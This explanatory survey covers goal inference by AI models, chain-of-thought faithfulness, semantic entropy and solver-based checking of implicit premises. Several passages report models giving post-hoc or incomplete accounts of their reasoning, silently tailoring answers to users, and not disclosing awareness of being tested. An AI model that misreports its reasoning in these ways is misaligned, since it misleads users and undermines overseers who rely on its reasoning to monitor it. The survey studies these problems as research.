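Planted hints are artificial, and a model might leave one out of its explanation only because it isn't worth mentioning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, each pair making one comparison in both directions. For example, one question asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and the other asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

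Each of 15 models answered every question 10 times. A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across that type of question, and the less accurate set of answers leaned the same way. These conditions were meant to separate systematic bias from ordinary mistakes.

The rivers question illustrates the bias. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no again, although the same facts give yes, arguing that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable until one reads them together. In other pairs of questions, models kept the argument but changed the facts,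 for example by giving a film two different release dates.

The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a longer allowance. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information when given the short allowance, but invented reasons for a yes or a no when given the long one. More reasoning can evidently lead a model to fill a gap that it would otherwise have left open, so longer thinking can't be relied on to make a model say that a goal is unclear.

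Arcuschin and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. Rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might genuinely lead to a different answer. They found preliminary evidence that part of the bias is already present in the model's internal activity before the reasoning starts, which suggests the reasoning is post hoc but doesn't prove it.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions, its written reasoning was still 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. The similarity suggests that much of the text would have read the same whatever the model concluded. It doesn't prove that identical arguments led to opposite conclusions, because two very similar texts can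 differ in one crucial word. In the memo case, "shorter texts take less effort to read and are easier to approve" could precede any of several goals.

### What has changed in newer models

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 recent models and found that they mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced the answer, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend on how the reasoning is judged. A second judging procedure raised DeepSeek's rate to 97.6% but lowered the rate for OLMo-3.1-32B from 81.0% to 71.9%. The average is higher than in Chen and colleagues' study, but this doesn't establish that models have improved, because the two studies used different models, hints and judges.

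Some newer models are also influenced less often by clues in the prompt. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. This makes the test less informative, because it depends on clues changing the model's answers. An online post, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, disputes the view that such tests are no longer useful. Even a model that ignores a professor's opinion might still be swayed by a user's occupation, which looks like legitimate background rather than a planted clue.

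Developers' own assessments of their models' written reasoning are mixed. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model then does. It reports that Mythos 5, a more recent model, does not always say when it is aware of being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card adds that the reasoning text of Mythos 5 is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

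The recent study closest to goal inference is *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 open-weight models on questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of which side the user was likely to favour. This evidence was either a plain summary of the user's outlook or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer that outlook. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how an assistant usually retrieves its notes about someone.

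Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mere mention of the cue. They checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Their main measure is the share of all answers that match the preference with no such record:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers where the reasoning records the decision)

If half of a model's answers followed the preference and the reasoning recorded the decision in 60% of those answers, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) would follow the preference without any record of the decision.

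All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. They also recorded it less often when the evidence came from a tool, which raised unrecorded adoption by 3 to 21 percentage points. Both conditions apply to an assistant that works from a stored guess about readers. The models could generally interpret the evidence, since the 11 that took a separate test each identified the user's side more than 80% of the time.

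Instructions helped only a little. Asking models to report how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and messages on seven models, but on four of those mainly because unrecorded adoption rose for messages. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, used to detect tailored answers, ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer added less than two points.

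The absolute rates are probably too high. Each answer could take one of two sides, so some would match the user's preference by chance, and in those cases there was no decision to record. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the evidence, but that doesn't show which side it would have taken on another attempt. The study also supplied the preferences and observed the answers, whereas in goal inference the cue would have to come from somewhere else and the goal would be the answer.

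### A cue test for inferred goals

The same test could show whether a model's account of how it inferred the goal "save readers' time" leaves something out. An evaluator would keep both drafts and the remark "I prefer draft B because it is shorter" unchanged, and change only the user's occupation from nurse to accountant. For each version, the evaluator would record the inferred goal and ask the model what it based the inference on. If the goal changes but the model cites only the draft's length, the account is unfaithful.

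Nobody seems to have run this test on people's explanations of their choices, but researchers have tested its parts separately. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) found that chatbots' recommendations shift with the user's racial identity, even when the user only hints at it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) separately controlled whether a conversation stated the user's demographic group and whether it contained stereotypical content, to separate their effects. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), a model had to describe the kind of user who would prefer one response to another. Since the model is already explaining a choice, researchers would only need to vary a cue and check the model's stated reasons.

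*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) offers a reusable method, which it applies to models' decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. For each attribute, the method compares a model's decisions on two versions of an application that differ in that attribute. Adding one sentence about membership of a minority religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve loans 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application and a manageable one when it approved it. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

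Suppose a researcher collects 200 explanations of choices and runs each with both occupations. The model infers "save readers' time" only for the nurse in 40 cases and only for the accountant in 15. In the other 145, the occupation makes no difference. Random variation between runs would push the goal in both directions about equally, so the imbalance is what matters. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues used, measures it as

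(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

If occupation had no effect, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Occupation therefore shifted the inferred goal by a net 12.5 percentage points. If the model mentioned occupation in only five of the 55 cases where the goal changed, its accounts would usually omit a cause.

An occupation that raises the chance of one goal for some memos and lowers it for others could produce no imbalance. Matton and colleagues' measure would still detect the occupation's effect, because it adds up the size of each shift regardless of direction. The measure needs several runs of each prompt, which is sensible anyway. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that models can give different answers and explanations to identical prompts, so one run is poor evidence about either.

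Researchers need to choose the cue carefully because occupation may be real evidence about a goal. Someone who writes grant applications for a living, for example, is more likely to face a word limit. Using this fact may be sensible, but the model's explanation is faithful only if it mentions the fact, even when using it improves the guess. To detect guesses that aren't based on evidence, researchers would need a cue that should carry no information, such as which draft is labeled B. The study of people's own goals described earlier could show whether nurses and accountants differ in why they want short memos.

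Changing the user's stated reason can also help test the model's account. Suppose that account is that the model relied on "because it is shorter". Replacing "shorter" with "friendlier" should then usually change the goal it infers. If it infers "save readers' time" either way, it was relying on general assumptions about memos, and its account overstates the role of the user's words.

### What an unfaithful account is still good for

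Several researchers think results like these make chain of thought look worse than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that the text is better understood as a scratchpad than as the model's account of itself. A model that needs the scratchpad to solve a problem has to write the important steps there. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test that gave models clues to questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. When models needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from that reasoning that they had used it.

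METR's result is a good reason to read a model's reasoning when interpreting the user takes several steps. A model that counts the words in each draft, finds a submission page with a 500-word limit, and notices that only draft B meets it will probably have to write some of that down. But a model can get from "shorter" to "save readers' time" in one step, without writing anything down. METR's result therefore gives the least assurance about the premises that models supply most often.

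It may also be too harsh to judge an account unfaithful because it omits a cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many such accounts are incomplete rather than false. It found that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when that reasoning never names the hint, and that mentions of some hints become more common when the model gets more attempts. The study's automated judge found only 31% of mentions, though the researchers report that this did not alter their findings. In the memo example, a model that leaves out the user's occupation may still have relied on the premise about busy readers. Both that premise and whatever made the model think of it for this user and not another deserve checking.

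A model's explanations also help people or other models predict what it will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's answers to new questions, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. A developer who asks an assistant for its premises can therefore expect to learn something about how it will treat similar remarks. But correctly predicting that the model will assume readers are busy doesn't show that the assumption is true.

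Finally, an unfaithful account can still contain a good argument. Carrying the 1 does give 95, and anyone can check that without knowing how Claude got the answer. Checking an argument is often more useful than investigating its origins, and a user can confirm or deny that busy people will read the memo even if that thought didn't produce the goal. But unlike the arithmetic, the argument about the memo rests on premises that depend on the user. The user also can't correct anything the model left out. If the guess came from the word "nurse", the user will see only a reasonable sentence about busy readers and won't know that there is an assumption about nurses to correct.

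## Detecting wrong premises by repeated sampling and confidence

A developer who can't rely on a model's account of its inference can still have the model make the same inference several times and compare the results. If the model has little basis for choosing one goal over another, its choice may be random, and a second attempt may produce a different goal. Semantic entropy measures how much the repeated answers differ in meaning.

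### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for factual questions. It has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Ask the model the same question several times (usually ten), leaving some randomness in its choice of words.
2. **Group.** Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. As answers to a question about France's capital, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. Another language model makes these judgements.
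3. **Measure the spread.** Work out the share of answers in each group, *p*(*c*), and calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

The result is zero when every answer means the same thing and highest when the answers are spread evenly over many groups. The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The main version of the method also weights answers by the probabilities the model gave to their words, but just counting answers worked about as well.

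Suppose a developer shows a model the remark "I prefer draft B because it is shorter" ten times and asks what the user wants. The answers might divide between the three goals in any of these ways:

| Save readers' time | Meet a word limit | Remove repetition | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.09 nats |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 nats |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 nats |

The first result is close to the maximum for three groups (ln 3, or about 1.10), so the developer has good reason not to save any of these goals as known. The second gives much less reason for doubt, but a system that accepts low scores will still record the wrong goal if this user has a word limit to meet, because nine of the ten answers would then be wrong.

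### Results on factual questions

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, Google searches and simple maths problems. They used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and withheld the reference texts so that the models would make more mistakes. They calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. This measure is called AUROC, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance, while 1 is perfect.

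Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model. Entropy calculated from exact wording, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, scored 0.691. Having the model judge whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 lesser-known people, and found that 45 of the 150 claims in them were false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the answers across the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

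The biography method would suit premises that the model has supplied. To test the premise that busy people will read the memo, a developer could repeatedly ask the model who will read it. The model might infer the goal "save readers' time" on every run but name managers as the readers on some runs and clients or new staff on others. The goal would then have zero entropy even though the model was guessing about the readers.

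The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. "Save managers' time" entails "save readers' time" if the managers are the readers, but the reverse isn't true, so a rule that requires each answer to entail the other puts them in separate groups. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) identifies this problem with nested answers such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". It also notes that semantic entropy can be high when there are several valid answers, even if the model isn't uncertain. For example, a user might want both to save readers' time and to remove repetition, in which case neither answer would be wrong. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) accounts for how similar the answers are to one another, and reports better results than semantic entropy on nine datasets.

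Answers such as "the goal is unclear" need a separate rule. Ten of them would form one group and get an uncertainty score of zero, just like ten matching confident guesses. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4, so they assigned the maximum uncertainty whenever more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear".

### Why a wrong goal can have low entropy

Semantic entropy depends only on a model's own output distribution, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes, so it doesn't take the user's actual goal into account. This matters less for trivia questions, which have one right answer, because a model that doesn't know the answer will often give several different ones. It matters more when a model has to infer someone's goal from a remark about a memo, because people with different goals can make exactly the same remark.

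In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the most favourable estimate for "save readers' time" was 71%. Suppose 100 users say only "because it is shorter", 71 of them have that goal, and the model infers it every time. The entropy is zero for all 100 users, including the 29 for whom the inferred goal is wrong. No cut-off could separate the two groups, because every user sends the same prompt and so gets the same score.

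A low score may also reflect how the model reports its guess rather than how sure it should be. If the model chose goals in proportion to their probabilities in that calculation (0.71, 0.05 and 0.24), the entropy would be about 0.73 nats. If it always reported the most likely goal, the entropy would be zero, even though the assumptions about people who write memos would be the same.

Repeated sampling can detect arbitrary errors because they vary between runs. A premise such as "the readers are busy" comes from background knowledge that is present on every run, so the model can repeat the same wrong premise. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee factual accuracy.

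Ten samples may also be too few to reveal an alternative the model sometimes considers. If the model mentions a word limit on 10% of runs, ten samples have a 35% chance of all missing it (0.9¹⁰). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tries to correct for meanings missing from the sample. One standard correction, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of answers whose meaning appears only once. For the 9/1 split, it suggests that about 10% of further answers would have a meaning not yet seen. When all ten answers agree, the estimate is zero, so the correction doesn't help in the most misleading case.

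### How common are confident errors?

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested semantic entropy and 12 other methods on tasks including trivia, financial summaries and reading handwritten cheques. Depending on the task, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their sampled answers in one group, and therefore zero entropy. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, so it was often no better than chance.

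These results are not directly comparable with the 0.790 from 2024. The datasets were small (30 to 200 examples each), and Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical similarity score instead of entailment. Two long summaries that differ in one important figure can be almost identical by that score. The 99% came from the financial summaries, where another method that used degrees of similarity instead of groups reached 0.75 with GPT-5.4, so some of the apparent agreement probably came from the grouping.

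Pawar and colleagues also used the probabilities that models assign to individual words or parts of words. When all the answers to a question fell into one group, these probabilities usually showed more uncertainty if the answers were wrong. But depending on the task, 21% to 56% of the wrong cases showed less uncertainty than the typical right one. A stock phrase such as "save readers' time" could have a high probability just because people often write it.

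In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They selected trivia questions that the model got right on all six attempts, then made small changes to the prompt, such as adding a message from a child who wanted help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting wrong answers were above the threshold for high certainty, which was the value that best separated right from wrong answers in a balanced sample.

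Some of these errors recurred under a different prompt. When Simhi and colleagues used semantic entropy to measure certainty, the sets of confident errors from two prompts overlapped by 7% to 27%, compared with 3% to 11% for randomly chosen errors. The study shows that a model can be consistently wrong even when it has the right information, but not how often a model is confidently wrong about information it has no access to, such as a user's unstated word limit.

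Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from GPT-4.1 models on difficult science and maths questions. On the four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate overall, reached the same level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. Agreement was still weakly related to accuracy for every model tested.

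The larger model's errors often persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Usually, though, only two or three students tested each question. Ding shuffled the options and found that some of the models' apparent confidence came from a preference for certain positions in the list. A developer who asks a model to choose among listed goals should therefore change the order between runs.

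On 50 science questions, combining agreement among repeated answers with the model's self-reported confidence identified correct answers about as well as agreement alone, but the sample was too small to rank the methods reliably. Results were also uneven when models audited their own claims about users.

Simhi et al. and Ding both suggest that later training may cause overconfidence, because it can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate. Neither study proves this. If they are right, the models people use as assistants may be especially likely to repeat the same wrong goal.

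### Whether several models help

Using several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They would have agreed only a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, so adding a model from a second company removes little of the problem. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors.

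Ding found a similar pattern in an exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models. In the two smaller of three size classes, the models gave the same wrong answer more often than expected from how often each model chose each option. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 items. Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, so the important finding is how often all four were wrong at once.

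Shared training data is a plausible cause, but these studies don't isolate it. Some questions also have one wrong answer that is particularly tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to allow for this by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would coincide anyway. Its measure of shared failure is

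(both wrong with the same answer) / (at least one wrong)

A developer could use this measure for goals if users had recorded what they wanted. If two models were both right about 60 of 100 remarks and inferred the same wrong goal for 20 of the other 40, the rate would be 20/40, or 50%. No study seems to have measured this rate for explanations of choices. Models trained on similar writing about memos could easily all assume that the reader is in a hurry.

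Changing the form of the task can make errors less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming requirements into formal specifications. Pairs of wrong specifications contained the same mistake less often when the two were written in different formal languages. The share fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. The improvement was small, and many pairs still contained the same mistake.

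Disagreement between models is still useful. If only one of five models suggests a word limit, the developer has an alternative to consider, which a majority vote would discard.

### Keeping several goals open

Instead of choosing one goal and then checking whether repeated answers agree with it, a system can keep a list of possible goals with a probability for each. GOOD, short for "goals from open-ended dialogue", does this during a conversation. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe the first version, which works as follows:

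1. **Propose goals.** A language model suggests goals that fit the conversation so far.
2. **Simulate users.** For each goal, a model role-plays a person who has it.
3. **Score the goals.** The program calculates how probable the user's actual words would be if the simulated person were speaking.
4. **Update the probabilities.** Bayes' rule raises the probability of goals that explain the words well and lowers the others.
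5. **Act and revise the list.** The system acts on the likeliest goals and drops those that remain unlikely or no longer apply.

The list also includes an "unspecified goal", for which the model role-plays a person without being told what that person wants. If this simulation explains the user's words better than any other goal on the list, the system looks for new goals. For example, if the list contains only "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles" besides the unspecified goal, and the user asks for something refreshing, the system should add to the list.

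One test of the scoring step used multiple-choice questions with four rephrasings of each option. The program had to find a rephrasing of the correct option by checking which rephrasing best predicted the original wording. An 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 94.4% of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 88.3% of the time. But recognising the same idea in different words is much easier than inferring an idea the user left out.

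Ma and colleagues also tested the complete GOOD system on grocery shopping and tasks for a simulated household robot. GPT-4o-mini played the users, each with a written profile of preferences. Human judges did not rate GOOD's results statistically significantly better than those of a version that used the conversation without tracking goals. But GOOD beat a version that tracked goals using simple prompts instead of probabilities.

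#### The later version

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) puts the method in a more general setting. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. "Open-universe" means the designer doesn't have to list the possible goals in advance, and the goals can change. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later add that it mustn't contain dairy.

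In the experiments for this paper, the probabilistic version no longer scored the user's words through role-play. A model compared two sets of goals at a time and judged which was likelier given the conversation. A clear win added 2 to a set's win score, and a clear loss added 2 to its loss score. If both sets seemed likely, each gained 1 for a win, and if both seemed unlikely, each gained 1 for a loss. The program then estimated each set's underlying win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion:

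α = win score + 1, β = loss score + 1, mean = α / (α + β)

The system could act on a set of goals once the mean reached 0.85 and the variance was at most 0.02. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, since they give α = 7, β = 1, a mean of 0.875 and a variance of about 0.012. The estimate becomes more certain with each comparison, even though the user has said nothing new. It measures how consistently the model ranks a set of goals above the alternatives, not the probability that the user has those goals.

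This time, human judges did prefer the results of goal tracking. They gave these average scores to the versions that used GPT-4.1-mini:

| Task | No goal tracking | Goals with estimated win rates | Goals ranked by simple prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 65.1% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| Household robot | 43.8% | 63.5% | 61.9% |

Keeping an explicit list of goals seems to have helped, but the human ratings provide little evidence that the probabilities in particular did. Part of the robot's improvement may have come from better planning, because the system without goal tracking sometimes got stuck repeating useless actions. The tests covered only ten shopping profiles and four robot profiles. They scored the final basket or the robot's actions, not whether the inferred goals were correct or the probabilities accurate. The simulated users also had written preferences they could reveal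 when asked, whereas a user who says only "because it is shorter" may leave out the decisive fact.

#### Where a wrong premise can enter

A wrong premise can enter GOOD when the model proposes goals. Suppose it lists "save readers' time" and "remove repetition" but not a word limit. With the earlier priors of 0.6 and 0.2 and equal likelihoods, the two listed goals receive probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which leaves none for the word limit. The "unspecified goal" might not expose the omission, since someone who wanted to save readers' time could also say "because it is shorter."

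The simulated users are another source of error. A model role-playing someone with a word limit has to decide whether that person would mention it. In the earlier calculation, changing that decision moved the probability of a word limit from 0.05 to 0.31. If the model is wrong about how such people talk, Bayes' rule will give a precise but wrong probability.

Small errors in the simulation can also compound, because the program multiplies the probabilities of all the user's words. If each of 20 words is 10% more probable under one role than under another, the whole remark is about 6.7 times as probable (1.1²⁰). The later version avoids this calculation but has a similar weakness, since a model that associates memos with busy readers may favour the goal involving busy readers in every comparison.

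### Uncertainty about meaning and about the right answer

A model can be unsure of the user's goal, or know the goal but be unsure how to achieve it. A user who says only "because it is shorter" leaves the goal unclear. If the user says "I have a 500-word limit", the goal is clear, but the model may still miscount the words.

Researchers often call uncertainty from a vague request *aleatoric* and uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge *epistemic*, but they don't use the terms consistently. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) uses them this way and treats agreement between samples as a measure of both kinds combined. It reports that such measures work much worse when questions are ambiguous. *Semantic Energy* (2025) instead uses "aleatoric" for randomness in the model's output, and argues that semantic entropy captures only this randomness. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the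 two kinds.

One way to separate them is to write several clarified versions of a request and sample answers to each. For the memo, the calculation would be

H(revision) = I(revision; goal) + H(revision | goal)

H(revision) is the entropy of the model's revisions when the goal is unclear, computed after averaging the distribution of revisions over the possible goals. H(revision | goal) is the average entropy after the model is told the goal. The difference, I(revision; goal), is the part of the entropy that comes from not knowing what the user meant.

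Suppose the model adds a summary in four of ten revisions, leaves the text alone in three, and replaces the repetition in three. The entropy of these choices is 1.09 nats. If telling the model the goal makes it choose the same revision every time, all 1.09 nats comes from uncertainty about the goal. If the revisions still split 4/3/3 whatever goal it is given, all the uncertainty is about how to achieve the goal.

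The methods differ in which uncertainty they measure:

| Method | What the user meant | How to achieve a known goal |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of inferred goals | Only differences between goals the model produces | Not measured |
| Semantic entropy of revisions | Included | Included, but not separated |
| Word probabilities for an inferred goal | Mixed with uncertainty about wording | Not measured |
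| Agreement between models on the goal | Only differences between goals the models produce | Not measured |
| Sampling from clarified requests | Measured for the goals in the clarifications | Measured separately |
| GOOD's probabilities or win rates | Measured only among the listed goals | Not measured |

If a model writes the clarified requests, they have the same weakness as GOOD's list. When the model fails to generate a possible requirement, such as a word limit, the calculation will understate how unclear the user's remark is.

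## Detecting wrong premises by writing out the derivation

If a model assumes on every run that busy people will read the memo, repeated sampling won't expose the assumption. Writing out the derivation will, provided the assumption gets a line of its own. The procedure has five steps:

1. List what the person said, in their own words.
2. List every supplied premise separately, including any that seem too obvious to mention.
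3. Translate both lists into a form that software can check, such as logical formulas.
4. Test whether the goal follows from the two lists together.
5. Label each premise as stated, inferred from evidence, or assumed.

For the remark about draft B, the result might look like this:

| Line | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user prefers draft B because it is shorter. | Stated |
| 2 | Busy people will read the memo. | Assumed |
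| 3 | Shorter memos take less time to read. | Inferred from evidence about reading speed |
| 4 | Anyone who prefers a memo for its shortness, when busy people will read it, wants to save those readers' time. | Assumed |
| 5 | The user wants to save readers' time. | Follows from lines 1, 2 and 4 |

A model can write this table itself, but it may be too lenient with the labels, as some models were when they audited their own claims about users. An "inferred" label should therefore point to evidence that a reviewer can open, such as a submission page that gives a word limit. The table can be useful even if it doesn't show how the model actually reached its guess, because a reviewer can still question line 2.

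### Programs that learned from failed proofs

Explanation-based learning already produced proofs that listed every rule they used. Some programs of the same period also used failed proofs as clues to missing knowledge.

David Wilkins built ODYSSEUS in the 1980s to improve an expert system by watching a human expert, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. It tried to explain each of the expert's actions using a general strategy for diagnosis and a separate store of medical facts. When an explanation failed, ODYSSEUS looked for a missing fact that would complete it. For example, if a doctor who suspects meningitis asks whether bright light hurts the patient's eyes, a program can't explain the question without a rule that sensitivity to light is a sign of meningitis. If that rule is missing, adding it completes the explanation.

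Anyone reviewing that repair would see one new rule, the question that prompted it and the explanation it completed, and could look the rule up in a medical textbook. ODYSSEUS also had a fixed account of what the doctor was trying to do, so a failed explanation pointed to a missing fact. An assistant reading the remark about draft B has to guess both the facts and the goal, so it can complete the explanation in many more ways.

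When a system's reasoning leads to a mistake, someone also has to work out which piece of knowledge caused it. An earlier program, TEIRESIAS, relied on its user to explain why a rule had failed. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (Smith, Winston and colleagues, 1985) describes a system that used a "justification structure" instead. From this network of dependencies, the system could construct possible explanations of the failure and trace it to specific pieces of knowledge. The table for draft B allows the same kind of search. If the user objects to a summary for busy readers, the mistake must be in line 1, 2 or 4, because the goal doesn't depend on line 3.

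Researchers at UT Austin later used abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, to propose changes to a knowledge base that didn't fit a set of data. One of their systems, FORTE, debugged students' simple Prolog programs using examples of correct and incorrect output. Those examples also showed whether a repair worked. A single remark about a memo doesn't provide such a test, so several repairs can look equally good.

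### Checking generated premises with a solver

These older programs needed rules that someone had written by hand. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, a language model supplies the missing premises instead. DeepSeek v3.2 receives a premise and a claim and writes one, two or three short steps that lead from one to the other. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and another program converts the graph into a logical formula. A solver then tests whether this combination is contradictory:

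premises ∧ ¬claim

If it is, the claim follows, because the premises can't all be true while the claim is false.

Most ordinary arguments would fail under strict logic, since "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" are different formulas. The system therefore treats two parts of formulas as the same when their similarity score is above a threshold. The tiger example scores 0.85, which is enough if the threshold is 0.6.

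The tests used Habernal and colleagues' collection of debate arguments and a set of short stories with a gap in the middle. In one story, Jane teaches piano but spends the morning drinking coffee and reading a book. The missing premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table shows how often the solver accepted the claim or ending on 250 items per dataset where accepting was correct.

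| Premises added | Stories | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated premise | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated premises | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated premises | 71.6% | 56.0% |

Generated premises clearly helped the solver reach the expected answer. But the solver also accepted half of the story endings without any added premises, although these items are supposed to be missing one. The likely cause is loose matching. The formulas are built from "and" and "not", so a claim tends to pass when each of its parts resembles some part of the premises, and a longer chain of premises has more parts that could match.

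The solver also had to reject claims when DeepSeek had written a deliberately unhelpful chain. Its best F1 scores on this task were 0.75 for stories and 0.72 for debates. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Half of the items had unhelpful chains, so a program that rejected every claim would have scored 0.67, the same as the system scored with the datasets' own premises. These scores use the threshold that worked best on the same items, so scores on new material would probably be lower.

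Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, applied the method to networks of statements that support or attack one another. They took 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts, split equally among support, attack and no relation. One text argues that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. DeepSeek connected the smell to the claim by writing that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air, and so on. It wrote six steps for each pair in which one statement supported or attacked the other, and the researchers always discarded the sixth because it often repeated the claim.

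Accuracy rose from 42.6% without added premises to 55.5% with four steps, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. However, Feng and Hunter told DeepSeek whether each pair was a case of support or attack before it wrote anything, and it wrote no premises for unrelated pairs, so extra text appeared only where the right answer was support or attack. That design suits their aim of making a known relation explicit, but it can't show that the method would discover the relation. The equivalent for draft B would be to tell a model that the user wants to save readers' time and then ask it for premises that prove this. Even with this help, the solver recovered only about half of the support and attack relations.

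### Repairing explanations that people wrote

A stricter checker gives more useful information about where an explanation fails. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) combines language models with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. In its system, Explanation-Refiner, a language model translates a human-written explanation into logic and drafts a proof. If Isabelle rejects a step, the model is given the failed step and rewrites the explanation, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

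A later version of the system exposes a gap this way. The premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation adds only that the man and woman are at the park. Isabelle can derive that there is a man and a woman, but not that there are people outside, because nothing in the explanation connects being at a park with being outdoors.

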